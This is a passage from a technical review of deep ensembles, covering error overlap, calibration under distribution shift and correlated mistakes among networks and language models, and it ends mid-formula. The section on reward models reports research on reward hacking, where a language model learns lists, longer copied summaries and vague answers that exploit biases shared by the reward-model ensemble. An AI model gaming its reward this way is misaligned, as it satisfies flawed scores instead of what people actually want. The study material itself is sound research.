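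The central comparison was between an ensemble of four ResNet-18s and one WideResNet-18-4, a similar network with wider layers. The ensemble classified 94.26% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and the wide network 94.28%, and both had a Brier score of about 0.084.

The ensemble and the wide network could still make different mistakes despite their equal averages, so Abe and colleagues calculated how much each improved on the Brier score of a single ResNet-18 for each test image. Across images, the two improvements had a correlation of 0.81, and of 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set on which networks do worse.

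Both improvements are measured from the same ResNet-18, which inflates these correlations. Even if the three Brier scores were independent and had equal variance, the two improvements would have a correlation of 0.5. The control comparisons are better evidence. The ensemble's improvements resembled the wide network's about as closely as those of two equally accurate ensembles, or two equally accurate single networks, resembled each other. The wide network therefore seems to have corrected mostly the same mistakes as the ensemble, as the equivalence theorem for very wide models would suggest.

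Abe and colleagues showed that a single network can match an ensemble's accuracy, but they didn't test which of the two needs fewer resources to reach it. In most layers the number of weights grows with the square of the width, so four networks have about as many weights as one network twice as wide. Which option is better for the same resources depends on the task. Abe and colleagues point out that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward. Adding members to an ensemble needs no new design.

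### Disagreement relative to error

In *When are ensembles really effective?*, Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) wanted to predict whether more members would be worth training. They measured the gain, G, as the share of the average member's errors that a majority vote removes. If the average member's error rate is 10% and the vote's is 8%, G is 20%. They related G to the disagreement-error ratio, D/p, where D is the share of inputs on which two randomly chosen members give different answers and p is the members' average error rate.

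The gain cannot exceed this ratio. A vote can only correct a member on inputs where the two disagree. Because the vote picks the most popular answer, a random member disagrees with the vote no more often than with another random member. The vote's error rate is therefore at most D below the average member's, and dividing by p gives the bound.

A lower bound needs a further condition, which Theisen and colleagues call competence. With the difficulty θ(x) counted over the ensemble's own members, competence requires that, for every t from 0 to 1/2, inputs with θ between t and 1/2 are at least as common as inputs with θ between 1/2 and 1 − t. In other words, inputs that a majority gets wrong must not outnumber the corresponding inputs that only a minority gets wrong. For a competent ensemble and K classes,

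$$\frac{D}{p} \;\geq\; G \;\geq\; \frac{2(K-1)}{K}\cdot\frac{D}{p} - \frac{3K-4}{K}$$

Theisen and colleagues also prove that the error rate of a competent ensemble's vote is never higher than the average error rate of its members. The competence condition rules out cases like the earlier example, in which an eighth of inputs had a difficulty of 0.8 and voting increased the error rate.

With two classes, two members disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong. This ties the ratio to the error correlation from the theory of voting:

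$$\frac{D}{p} = 2(1-p)(1-\rho)$$

For two classes, the lower bound is D/p − 1. At an error rate of 10%, it guarantees a gain only if ρ is below about 0.44. The bounds are also loose. When 30% of inputs have a difficulty of 1/3 and the rest have a difficulty of 0, D/p is 1.33 and the lower bound guarantees a gain of at least 33%, but a vote among very many networks would remove every error.

In practice, the ratio predicted the gain better than the bounds suggest. Theisen and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between the two in most of their experiments, with a correlation of at least 0.96 in six of eight settings. The competence condition also held on the test data they examined.

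Theisen and colleagues varied network width and training batch size in ensembles of five ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. The ratio fell below 1 only among networks that fit every training label, and combining those networks produced much smaller gains. Ensembles of 25 copies of BERT, a large language model, also gained little when trained further on seven small text tasks.

Two other kinds of ensemble gained a lot. One consisted of 100 networks whose weights came from Bayesian sampling, which draws from the many settings compatible with the data instead of searching for the best fit. The other was a random forest of 100 decision trees. A tree stops growing once it fits its training data, so it never becomes as overparameterised as a large network, and the gain from combining trees stays high.

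However, a large gain over the average member isn't a reason to prefer a model. Members that fit the data poorly can leave more errors for a vote to correct and still form a worse ensemble than members that rarely disagree.

A builder who has trained two networks can easily estimate the ratio by counting their disagreements on unlabelled inputs and measuring their errors on a labelled test set, and can then decide whether a third network is likely to help. If each network is wrong on 5% of inputs and they disagree on 1%, the ratio is 0.2, and more networks of the same kind are unlikely to remove more than a fifth of the errors.

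Comparisons can also be unfair to the ensemble. Researchers usually choose settings such as weight decay to suit a single network, then reuse them for every member. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, instead chose the settings that gave the best ensemble, on four tasks with images, graphs, tables and text. This generally matched or improved the ensemble's performance, though the size of the effect varied a lot. The clearest benefits came from jointly choosing when to stop training and how confident the final probabilities should be. Both take little extra computation, whereas choosing weight decay jointly means training a whole ensemble for every candidate value. Published gains may therefore be somewhat smaller than a well-tuned ensemble would achieve, but a fair test would tune the larger single network equally well.

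### Corrupted photographs

Much of the reputation of deep ensembles for robustness comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on copies with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each. They compared ensembles of ten networks with baselines that included a single network and several methods that needed less computation than an ensemble. One of these was temperature scaling, which divides a network's logits by a constant chosen on held-out data to make its probabilities more realistic.

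The table gives the Brier score and the calibration error, which is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. The median is taken over all the distorted test sets, and the upper quartile is the value that the worst quarter of them exceed.

| Test images | Brier score, one network | Brier score, ensemble | Calibration error, one network | Calibration error, temperature scaling | Calibration error, ensemble |
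|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.425 | 0.299 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.747 | 0.572 | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.914 | 0.835 | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |

The ensembles improved both accuracy and calibration, and beat the other methods on most kinds of shift. Five members gave most of the benefit. But the accuracy and calibration of every method, including the ensembles, got worse as the distortion increased.

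Other methods sometimes did better than the ensembles. On heavily shifted images of handwritten digits, a method that learns a probability distribution for each weight did better. In predicting clicks on advertisements, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once more than 60% of the category labels had been scrambled. A harder task was to classify bacterial DNA sequences, some from ten groups in the training data and others from groups absent from it. The ensemble was again the best method, but it was right on fewer than 65% of the sequences to which it gave a confidence of at least 0.9.

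Ovadia and colleagues tried to check whether the ensemble's advantage came from having more weights. They trained single networks with twice as many filters (the pattern detectors in each layer), and these did no better than the original networks under medium or strong distortion. This result may not contradict the match that Abe and colleagues found between an ensemble and a wide network, because doubling the filters gives a network about four times as many weights, while the ensemble had ten times as many. Also, the important comparison is between an ensemble and a single network that are equally accurate on ordinary images, and Ovadia and colleagues did not choose their wider network to meet that condition.

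### From ordinary accuracy to shifted accuracy

Networks that do better on ordinary test images usually also do better on shifted ones, and the relationship is often regular enough to predict one error rate from the other. If ensembles were specially protected against shift, they would make fewer errors on shifted images than single networks with the same error rate on ordinary images.

Abe and colleagues found no such advantage. Their shifted test sets included CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its pictures from ImageNet, and ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test. The ensembles and the single networks followed almost the same line. The accuracies of four systems trained on CIFAR-10 show how little the type of system mattered:

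| System | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of VGG-11 networks | 93.4% | 67.9% |
| Ensemble of GoogLeNet networks | 93.7% | 69.1% |
| One WideResNet-18-2 | 93.9% | 68.6% |
| One WideResNet-18-4 | 94.3% | 68.8% |

All four made about five times as many errors on the new images. Log loss, Brier score and one measure of calibration gave the same result, but by another measure of calibration the ensembles had some advantage on CIFAR-10.1. Mixing four networks of different designs didn't help either. Under the strongest distortions, the single networks' results no longer fell on the line, but the ensembles' results still overlapped with them.

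This doesn't conflict with the gains that Ovadia and colleagues measured. An ensemble beats its members on shifted images because it beats them on ordinary images, and a single network as good as the ensemble on ordinary images should do about as well on shifted ones. Yang and colleagues (2025) found that a large network did worse under shift than an ensemble that used the same amount of computation. The large network may have been less accurate than the ensemble on ordinary images, or the rule may not hold for their networks.

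Abe and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between members provides information about shift that single networks don't. They used a quadratic measure of uncertainty to split an ensemble's uncertainty into the average uncertainty of its members and the variance between them. Members disagreed more on shifted images, but when the members' average uncertainty was the same, disagreement on ordinary and shifted images usually differed by only a few per cent. In these experiments, the members' individual probabilities already contained most of the information about shift.

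Simulations in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) gave a similar result for finding errors. When a reviewer could check only 10% of a classifier's decisions, choosing those with the most disagreement among 3 to 50 ensemble members caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the errors than choosing those with the most uncertain averaged probabilities. A builder who already has an ensemble should therefore keep using the averaged probabilities rather than rely on disagreement alone.

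### How a shift makes inputs harder for every member

The theory of voting explains why even a large ensemble can lose its advantage when conditions change. If the networks were all trained on the same set of photographs, none of them taken in fog, then fog can raise the difficulty θ(x) of many inputs for all the networks at once.

Take the earlier population in which 30% of inputs have a difficulty of 1/3 and the rest have none, and suppose there are two classes. Now let fog raise the difficulty of those same inputs to 2/3:

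| | Ordinary conditions | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| One member fails | 10% | 20% |
| Vote of 3 fails | 7.8% | 22.2% |
| Very large vote fails | 0% | 30% |
| Two members disagree | 13.3% | 13.3% |

A single member's error rate doubles, while that of a three-member vote nearly triples. A very large vote goes from never failing to failing on every hard input. Two members disagree on an input with probability 2θ(1 − θ), which is the same for 1/3 and 2/3, so an alarm based only on the disagreement rate would not detect the change.

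Real shifts are usually less extreme, since some inputs go from easy to moderately hard and disagreement rises. But measurements made in ordinary conditions can't rule out the pattern in the table. The test set, or better still the training set, would have to include photographs taken in fog.

### Simulating physical equations

Applied researchers often choose an ensemble because it is easy to add to an existing method. *Enhanced accuracy through ensembling of randomly initialized auto-regressive models for time-dependent PDEs* (Khurjekar, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses one to speed up physical simulations. Its networks predict a system's next state from the previous three, then use that prediction as input for the following step, so small errors accumulate. The ensemble averages its members' predictions at every step, and every member continues from that average.

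Khurjekar and colleagues tested ensembles whose members differed in their random starting weights. The three data sets covered stress in a material with embedded fibres, a chemical reaction that forms patterns, and the flow of a shallow layer of fluid on a sphere. On average across the three, the ensemble's mean absolute error was 15% lower than the best member's and 33% lower than the worst member's. They give ensemble sizes in the text only for a separate test on the chemical reaction, where going from 2 members to 8 cut the error by 28% and going from 8 to 16 brought little further improvement.

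Comparison with the worst member is a poor measure of an ensemble's value, because a builder who tested the networks would never choose that one. The worst member also tends to be worse in a larger group, because there are more chances of a bad run. If the members' errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10% of their average, an ensemble no better than its average member would have an error about 9% lower than the worst of 4 members, and about 15% lower than the worst of 16.

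Beating the best member is more impressive, especially because the theory of averaging doesn't guarantee that the ensemble will beat even the average member here. The guarantee applies to a single prediction from a shared input, and after the first step the ensemble and its members work from different inputs. Still, a single larger network trained with the same computing power would have been a more useful baseline, but Khurjekar and colleagues did not include one.

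A forecast can also improve by a large percentage and still be poor. The table gives the relative error (the size of the error divided by the size of the true quantity) at the final time step.

| Simulation | Ensemble | Best member | Worst member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress in a material | 0.099 | 0.120 | 0.137 |
| Chemical reaction | 0.085 | 0.095 | 0.12 |
| Shallow fluid | 0.73 | 0.81 | 1.02 |

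A prediction of zero everywhere would have a relative error of 1. For the shallow fluid, the worst member was no better than that, and the ensemble's prediction was still far from the true flow. These gains are all in accuracy, and the study did not test whether the ensemble could estimate the uncertainty of its predictions.

### Graph networks: small gains and one failure

A survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still rates deep ensembles the gold standard for estimating uncertainty, though among the most computationally demanding methods, and notes that some methods using a single network are about as good at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Much of the ensembles' reputation rests on work with images. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested whether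 it carries over to data about connected things, such as atoms in a molecule or sensors on a road. The networks they studied repeatedly combine each point's information with that of its neighbours.

They compared ensembles of five networks with a single network of the same design on eight data sets, repeating each experiment ten times. They mainly measured the likelihood that each system assigned to the correct answers. On the classification tasks, the ensemble raised this likelihood by less than 1%, compared with about 20% in well-known studies of images. On the numerical tasks, the increase was typically about 5%. The largest was 14%, but that figure is uncertain. Ensembles of ten gave similar results, and the gains stayed below 3% under distribution shift.

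Most of this small gain was in accuracy. On two of the three numerical tasks that Vieira and colleagues examined in detail, they got nearly the whole improvement by combining the ensemble's average forecast with the uncertainty estimate of one randomly chosen member. Calibration sometimes worsened. When the task was to predict a property of small molecules, ensembling reduced the typical error from 0.384 to 0.362 but raised the calibration error from 0.568 to 0.595.

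The clear failure was in predicting traffic speeds on Californian roads. The ensemble's typical error was 13.6, about the same as a single network's 13.5 and better than the 16.4 from always predicting the average speed. But its probabilities were much worse than those from a fixed normal distribution fitted to the training speeds. Its log loss was 2.39, against 1.37 for the fixed distribution, so the geometric mean of the probability density it gave the true speeds was 2.8 times lower. Each network was overconfident, and because the members hardly disagreed, combining them did little to widen the range of likely speeds. A Bayesian version of the network beat the fixed distribution with a log loss of 1.32, so this kind of model could give useful uncertainty estimates.

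Vieira and colleagues trace the lack of disagreement to the way these networks smooth their predictions between neighbours. Define the energy of a set of predictions as the sum of the squared differences across all connections. If every network fits the labelled points exactly, then

$$\text{total variance between networks} \;\leq\; \frac{B - E_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

where B is an upper limit on the networks' average energy, E_min is the lowest energy that fits the labels, and λ is larger when the unlabelled points are better connected to the labelled ones.

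For example, suppose three sensors are in a row and the outer two have known speeds of 50 and 60. The smoothest prediction for the middle one is 55, which gives an energy of 5² + 5² = 50. If trained networks have an average energy of at most 58, the variance of their predictions for the middle sensor is at most (58 − 50)/2 = 4, so they mostly stay within a few units of 55. If a traffic jam has cut the true speed to 20, every member will probably miss it, and their agreement will make the forecast look reliable.

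The bound depends on how smooth the trained networks are, and it doesn't describe how training produces that smoothness. It fits the finding that the largest gain among the numerical tasks came on a data set where neighbouring points often have different values. Averaging the members' weights into one network generally gave worse performance than a single member, which suggests that the members had different weights but computed nearly the same function.

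The best of several single runs sometimes matched the ensemble or came close to it. For these networks, Vieira and colleagues suggest training a few and running only the one that does best on held-out data. This would retain much of the gain with a fraction of the computation at run time.

### El Niño forecasts

McAfee and Barnes used a much larger ensemble, of 100 networks, and a harder baseline, the best single network. Each network used three months of simulated ocean and wind data to predict which of four phases the tropical Pacific would be in during each of the next 24 months. The ensemble beat every member in both accuracy and the quality of its probabilities, with scores averaged over all 24 months. Unlike in some of the graph experiments, picking the best seed would not have matched the ensemble.

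For forecasts up to about three months ahead, the ensemble was still more accurate than its best member, but it had a worse log loss and Brier score. Its members were already well calibrated, so averaging them made the ensemble underconfident. For example, if each member gives its chosen phase a probability of 70% and is right 70% of the time, the average probability can't exceed 70%, but the ensemble may be right 75% of the time because averaging corrects some mistakes. The ensemble's probabilities improved only after temperature scaling, which largely corrected the underconfidence.

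McAfee and Barnes also tested the networks on simulated data from later in the 21st century, under a scenario of strong warming. The members' forecasts got worse, and so did the ensemble's, though more slowly. The members' disagreement grew from about 2040, as did the ensemble's advantage over its average member. The growth in that advantage is partly arithmetic, since the improvement in Brier score over the average member equals the variance between members.

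Disagreement was a better warning here than in the image experiments of Abe and colleagues. Under the warming scenario, the members' forecasts for more than about ten months ahead got worse while the members became slightly more confident on average, and only their disagreement revealed the problem. But disagreement was a poor guide to where the errors would be. It rose by similar amounts in every phase, even though forecasts that started from La Niña, the cool phase, worsened the most.

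One likely reason for the difference is that long-range forecasts of the Pacific are uncertain even in familiar conditions, so a member's stated uncertainty mostly reflects the unpredictability of the climate and is a poor guide to whether the member has seen similar data before. McAfee and Barnes showed that an ensemble can beat 100 networks of one design, but they did not train a single larger network for comparison, so their results do not show whether a better single network could have matched the ensemble.

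## Measured overlap of errors across seeds, methods and language models

Researchers have counted shared errors for models of many kinds, from copies of one network with new seeds to language models from competing companies.

### One network and 60,000 seeds

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 at each of four training lengths, changing only the seed. After the longest training, 64 passes through the data, the networks correctly classified an average of 94.42% of the 10,000 test images. The standard deviation between runs was 0.149 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

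Almost all of that spread comes from which images happen to be in the test set. When Jordan split the test set in half, the quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. Jordan estimates that the standard deviation between runs would be 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images. Choosing the seed with the best test score therefore barely improves accuracy on new images.

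The runs still differ on single images. About 36% of them got one particular test image right, and about 61% got another right. Both images came out right in 21.8% of runs, almost exactly the 22.0% that comes from multiplying the two rates. Jordan found the same for nearly every pair of images, so whether a run fails on one image says almost nothing about whether it fails on another. In that case the variance of test accuracy between runs is

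$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{n}\, E\big[\theta(1-\theta)\big]$$

where n is the number of test images and θ is the input difficulty from the theory of voting. The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149.

The independence Jordan describes is between errors on different images. Two networks' errors on the same image overlap, and the same formula shows how strongly. A standard deviation of 0.145 points implies that θ(1 − θ), the probability that one network fails on an image while a second gets it right, averages 2.1% across images. Each network fails on 5.6% of images, so two networks must fail together on about 3.5%, compared with 0.3% if their errors were independent. When one network is wrong, a network from another seed is wrong on the same image about 62% of the time, and the error correlation ρ is about 0.60.

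For tasks with two classes, the overlap follows from a property that Yiding Jiang and colleagues described in 2021. Among images that 30 to 40% of networks trained from different seeds label as cats, about 30 to 40% are cats. Jordan proves that the variance of test accuracy is then about p/(2n), where p is the error rate and n is the number of test examples, provided the runs hardly differ in quality. This formula closely matched the measured spread on 511 two-class tasks made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 classes. The property also implies that two networks both fail on a share p/2 of inputs, so when one fails, the other also fails half the time, however low the error rate. At an error rate of 1%, two networks would fail together fifty times as often as independent ones.

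How the networks are trained affects how much their errors overlap. Jordan lowered the networks' average accuracy to about 87.5% by either removing the random alterations of the training images or removing 80% of the images themselves. A large ensemble reached 91.2% in the first case and 89.8% in the second.

Networks trained from different seeds vary more in quality under distribution shift than on ordinary test data. Among 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation in quality was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Some seeds really do produce networks that are worse on sketches, and averaging several networks protects against having picked a bad one.

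### Why raw agreement is misleading

If two networks are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of inputs. At 50% accuracy, that figure falls to 50%. Accurate networks match more often simply because both are usually right.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed a correction in 2020 called error consistency:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = (1-p_1)(1-p_2) + p_1 p_2$$

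Here c_obs is the observed share of matches and c_exp is the share expected from independent models with error rates p₁ and p₂. If p₁ = p₂, k equals ρ.

Correcting for the agreement expected from independent errors can remove an apparent difference between groups of networks. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found that pairs among 66 ImageNet networks of many designs matched on 85% of images on average, while pairs among 20 CIFAR-10 networks from an automatic search for good designs matched on 97.5%. Independent errors would already give 93.8% in the CIFAR-10 group, because its networks were 96.8% accurate, compared with 62% in the ImageNet group. After the correction, both groups come out at about 0.6.

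The ImageNet networks had an average error rate of 24.4%. Two networks that are either both right or both wrong on 85% of images are therefore both wrong on about 17%, compared with 6% by chance. The results for all 66 networks are even further from independence. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%. If their errors were independent, the chance of all 66 being right on an image would be at most about one in a hundred million, and the chance of all being wrong would be far smaller. Some of the images that every network got wrong may have doubtful labels, but no vote among these networks could have chosen the labelled class on any of them.

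### Other designs, other methods and other data

In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) tested whether errors overlap less when models differ in more than their seeds. They paired one ResNet-50, which was 76.5% accurate on ImageNet, with dozens of other models. In the main comparison every model was between 74% and 78% accurate, so differences in accuracy could not explain much. For each pair, they counted the images that exactly one model got right and measured the accuracy of the two models' combined output.

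The table gives six of the pairs. The columns on shared errors are calculated from the published accuracies and counts, and the correlation is the corrected value k. SimCLR first learns from ImageNet photographs without their labels, then trains on the labels. CLIP and ALIGN learn by matching pictures to text in much larger collections.

| Second model | Its accuracy | Both wrong | Expected by chance | Error correlation | Accuracy of the pair |
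|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, new seed | 76.2% | 19.4% | 5.6% | 0.76 | 77.3% |
| ResNet-50, heavier dropout | 75.0% | 19.4% | 5.9% | 0.74 | 77.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0, another design | 76.9% | 17.6% | 5.4% | 0.68 | 78.7% |
| SimCLR, another training method | 75.6% | 17.6% | 5.7% | 0.65 | 78.4% |
| CLIP, small version | 75.7% | 15.5% | 5.7% | 0.54 | 80.4% |
| ALIGN | 75.5% | 12.5% | 5.8% | 0.37 | 83.4% |

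Changing the network's design reduced the overlap in errors only a little, and changing the training settings reduced it almost not at all. The overlap fell much more between models trained on different data with different methods. ResNet-50 and ALIGN are still wrong on the same input about twice as often as independent models would be, but combining them corrected far more errors than combining two seeds. This ranking of changes matches what Partridge and others found for small networks in the 1990s, although few of those experiments had a second large source of data.

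Less overlap only partly explains ALIGN's large contribution. The averaged prediction also has to be correct when only one of the models is right. The figures in the table imply that it was correct on roughly 60% of such images for two seeds and roughly 80% for ResNet-50 and ALIGN. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues attribute this to specialisation. ResNet-50 did better on natural classes and CLIP on man-made ones, and each tended to be more confident on the images that it alone got right. Two networks from different seeds showed hardly any such difference in confidence.

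Part of the benefit probably came from ImageNet's labels. The ALIGN model in the table had never trained on them, so ResNet-50 could supply knowledge of how the labellers used each class. ALIGN's features with a simple classifier trained on those labels reached 84.7% alone, more than the pair's 83.4%. A larger version of CLIP that had also never trained on the labels had an error correlation of 0.40 with ResNet-50, lower than the 0.54 of the small version, whose final classifier had trained on them. Judging how much the different data contributed on their own would require two models that had both trained on the labels.

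A weak model can improve an ensemble if it is different enough from the other model. The small CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet's labels, classified only 63% of images correctly, but pairing it with ResNet-50 gave about 78% accuracy, slightly better than pairing two ResNet-50s. Pairing ResNet-50 with a very large network, however, gave 88.4% accuracy, lower than the 88.9% the large network achieved alone.

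### Members that share a pretrained model

Most language networks no longer start from random weights. Developers first pretrain a large model on general text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. Ensemble members that start from the same pretrained model share nearly all their starting weights. The fine-tuning seed sets only the starting weights of a small new part of the network and the order of the examples.

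In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured the harm this does in reward models, which score a language model's answers by predicting how much people would like them. Developers use the scores to choose among several answers or to train the language model further. In either case, the language model may produce answers that score well because the reward model is wrong about them, which is known as reward hacking.

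Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. They built two kinds of ensemble from these. The five members of a fine-tuning ensemble started from the same pretrained model, while each member of a pretraining ensemble started from a different one. The pretraining seed changed both the starting weights and the sample of text, since no model completed a full pass through the available text. The members of a pretraining ensemble therefore had nearly independent pretraining sets, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the text from that of the starting weights.

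All 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, but their choices differed. When two of the largest reward models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 26% if they didn't. Random picks would agree 1.6% of the time.

The next table shows how often a still larger reward model scored the chosen answer above an ordinary answer from the same language model. The ensembles averaged their members' scores and chose from 64 candidates for summaries and 32 for dialogue.

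| Task and size of each reward model | One reward model | Five, same pretraining | Five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million weights | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220 million weights | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

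Separate pretraining increased the gain in every row, and more than doubled it for summaries at the two larger sizes. The larger model used as judge was trained on the same human preferences as the ensemble members, so it may make some of the same mistakes. Under a second judge that was not trained on those preferences, separate pretraining also did better for summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly for dialogue.

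The table also allows a comparison between ensembles and single models of roughly equal total size. Five separately pretrained models with 770 million weights each (3.85 billion in total) did about as well on summaries as one model with 3 billion (85.0% against 85.3%), and slightly better on dialogue (79.2% against 77.9%). Five of the smallest models did worse than one model with 770 million weights on both tasks, and much worse on summaries.

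The ensembles were less successful when their scores were used to train the language model. Training moves the model's answers towards whatever scores well, and so away from the answers that the reward models learned from. A penalty normally keeps the language model near its starting point. With the smallest reward models, weakening this penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 on the summary task lowered the judge's score from −0.46 to −1.78 for single reward models. With a pretraining ensemble, the score fell less than half as much, from −0.34 to −0.82.

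Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for mistakes that every member shared. In dialogue, about 8% of the answers in the human preference data were lists, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. After training against the ensemble, the language model produced lists about half the time. Its summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, and ensembles of either kind helped little. A short, vague summary easily avoids factual errors, and every reward model rated it highly.

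Penalising disagreement did not solve the problem. One rule subtracted the standard deviation of the members' scores from their average, and another took the lowest score. Neither can detect a mistake on which the members agree. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training against a growing ensemble of unbiased reward models approaches the result of training against the true reward. If the reward models share a bias, it approaches the result of training against their biased average.

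Ensemble members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model aren't always similar. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation in real quality between runs was only 0.21 points for the smaller model but 2.08 for the larger one, because its fine-tuning was unstable. Such differences come from runs that went badly, and it is easier to discard those runs after testing than to average them in.

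### Language models from different companies

Separately developed language models differ in design, pretraining text and fine-tuning, so they might be the most independent ensemble members available. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using published answers to multiple-choice questions. The Helm collection covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and one from the company Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

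When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 12.7% by chance. These rates matter for a system that compares two models' answers and calls a person when they differ. On Helm, such a system would miss 60% of the pair's joint errors, rather than the third expected by chance. The rates don't show how often two models are wrong together, so they can't give ρ.

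Random guessing is a low baseline for how often models choose the same wrong answer, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to any reader. Mistakes in the answer key also raise the measured agreement. If the official answer is wrong, two good models will agree on the right one and be counted as sharing an error.

After adjusting for accuracy and the other factors measured, models from the same company agreed more, but only by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face questions. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. The fitted formula predicts that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, even from different companies, would choose the same wrong option about 74% of the time when both are wrong. Errors in the answer key would produce such a pattern, since they make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors, but nobody has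 shown that they account for all of it.

Different company names are also weak evidence of separate development. A Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

In another test, 20 language models rated how well applicants' CVs matched job descriptions. If each of 20 employers interviewed a quarter of the applicants, chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When a randomly chosen language model ranked the applicants for each employer, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were no doubt unsuitable, so this figure measures overlap in the models' decisions rather than in their errors.

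Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that covers both right and wrong answers. Error consistency treats two models as matching if both are wrong, even when they choose different wrong options, and it ignores how confident they are. Their measure, called CAPA, keeps the form of error consistency but replaces the two shares. Let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that the models give to option o. Then

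$$c_{\text{obs}} = \text{average over questions of } \sum_o p_1(o)\, p_2(o)$$

is how often the models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For questions with m options,

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions and always give their chosen option a probability of 1. Independent models would agree on 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 52%. If these two agree on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5.

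Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 language models and two sets of hard questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions accounted for little of this trend, which was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

CAPA depends on confidence, which could exaggerate such a trend. Two identical models that always assign a probability of 0.7 to the correct option and 0.1 to each of the other three have a c_obs of 0.52 and a CAPA of zero, the same CAPA as independent models. If better models are also more confident, their CAPA may rise for that reason alone. However, Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other measures, and Kim and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a measure that uses no probabilities.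 Both studies cover only multiple-choice questions and models released before mid-2025, so the effect may differ in size for current models that work through long tasks.

### An error floor for language model ensembles

In February 2026, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, used a statistical model of correlated errors to ask how much an ensemble of language models can achieve on yes-or-no questions. Their model is a Gaussian copula. It gives each language model j a hidden score on each question,

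$$Z_j = \sqrt{r}\, U + \sqrt{1-r}\;\xi_j$$

where U is a random number that all the models share on that question and ξ_j is each model's own. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and r is the correlation between two models' scores. A model answers wrongly if its score falls below a threshold, which is set so that it fails on the right share ε of questions. A low U therefore means a hard question.

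The correlation r between hidden scores is larger than the correlation ρ between right-or-wrong errors. For example, if two models each have an error rate of 20% and r = 0.55, both fail on 9.3% of questions, and ρ is 0.33.

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if all the models have the same error rate and the same positive r, then even the best possible rule for combining their answers leaves an error rate of

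$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{r}}\right)$$

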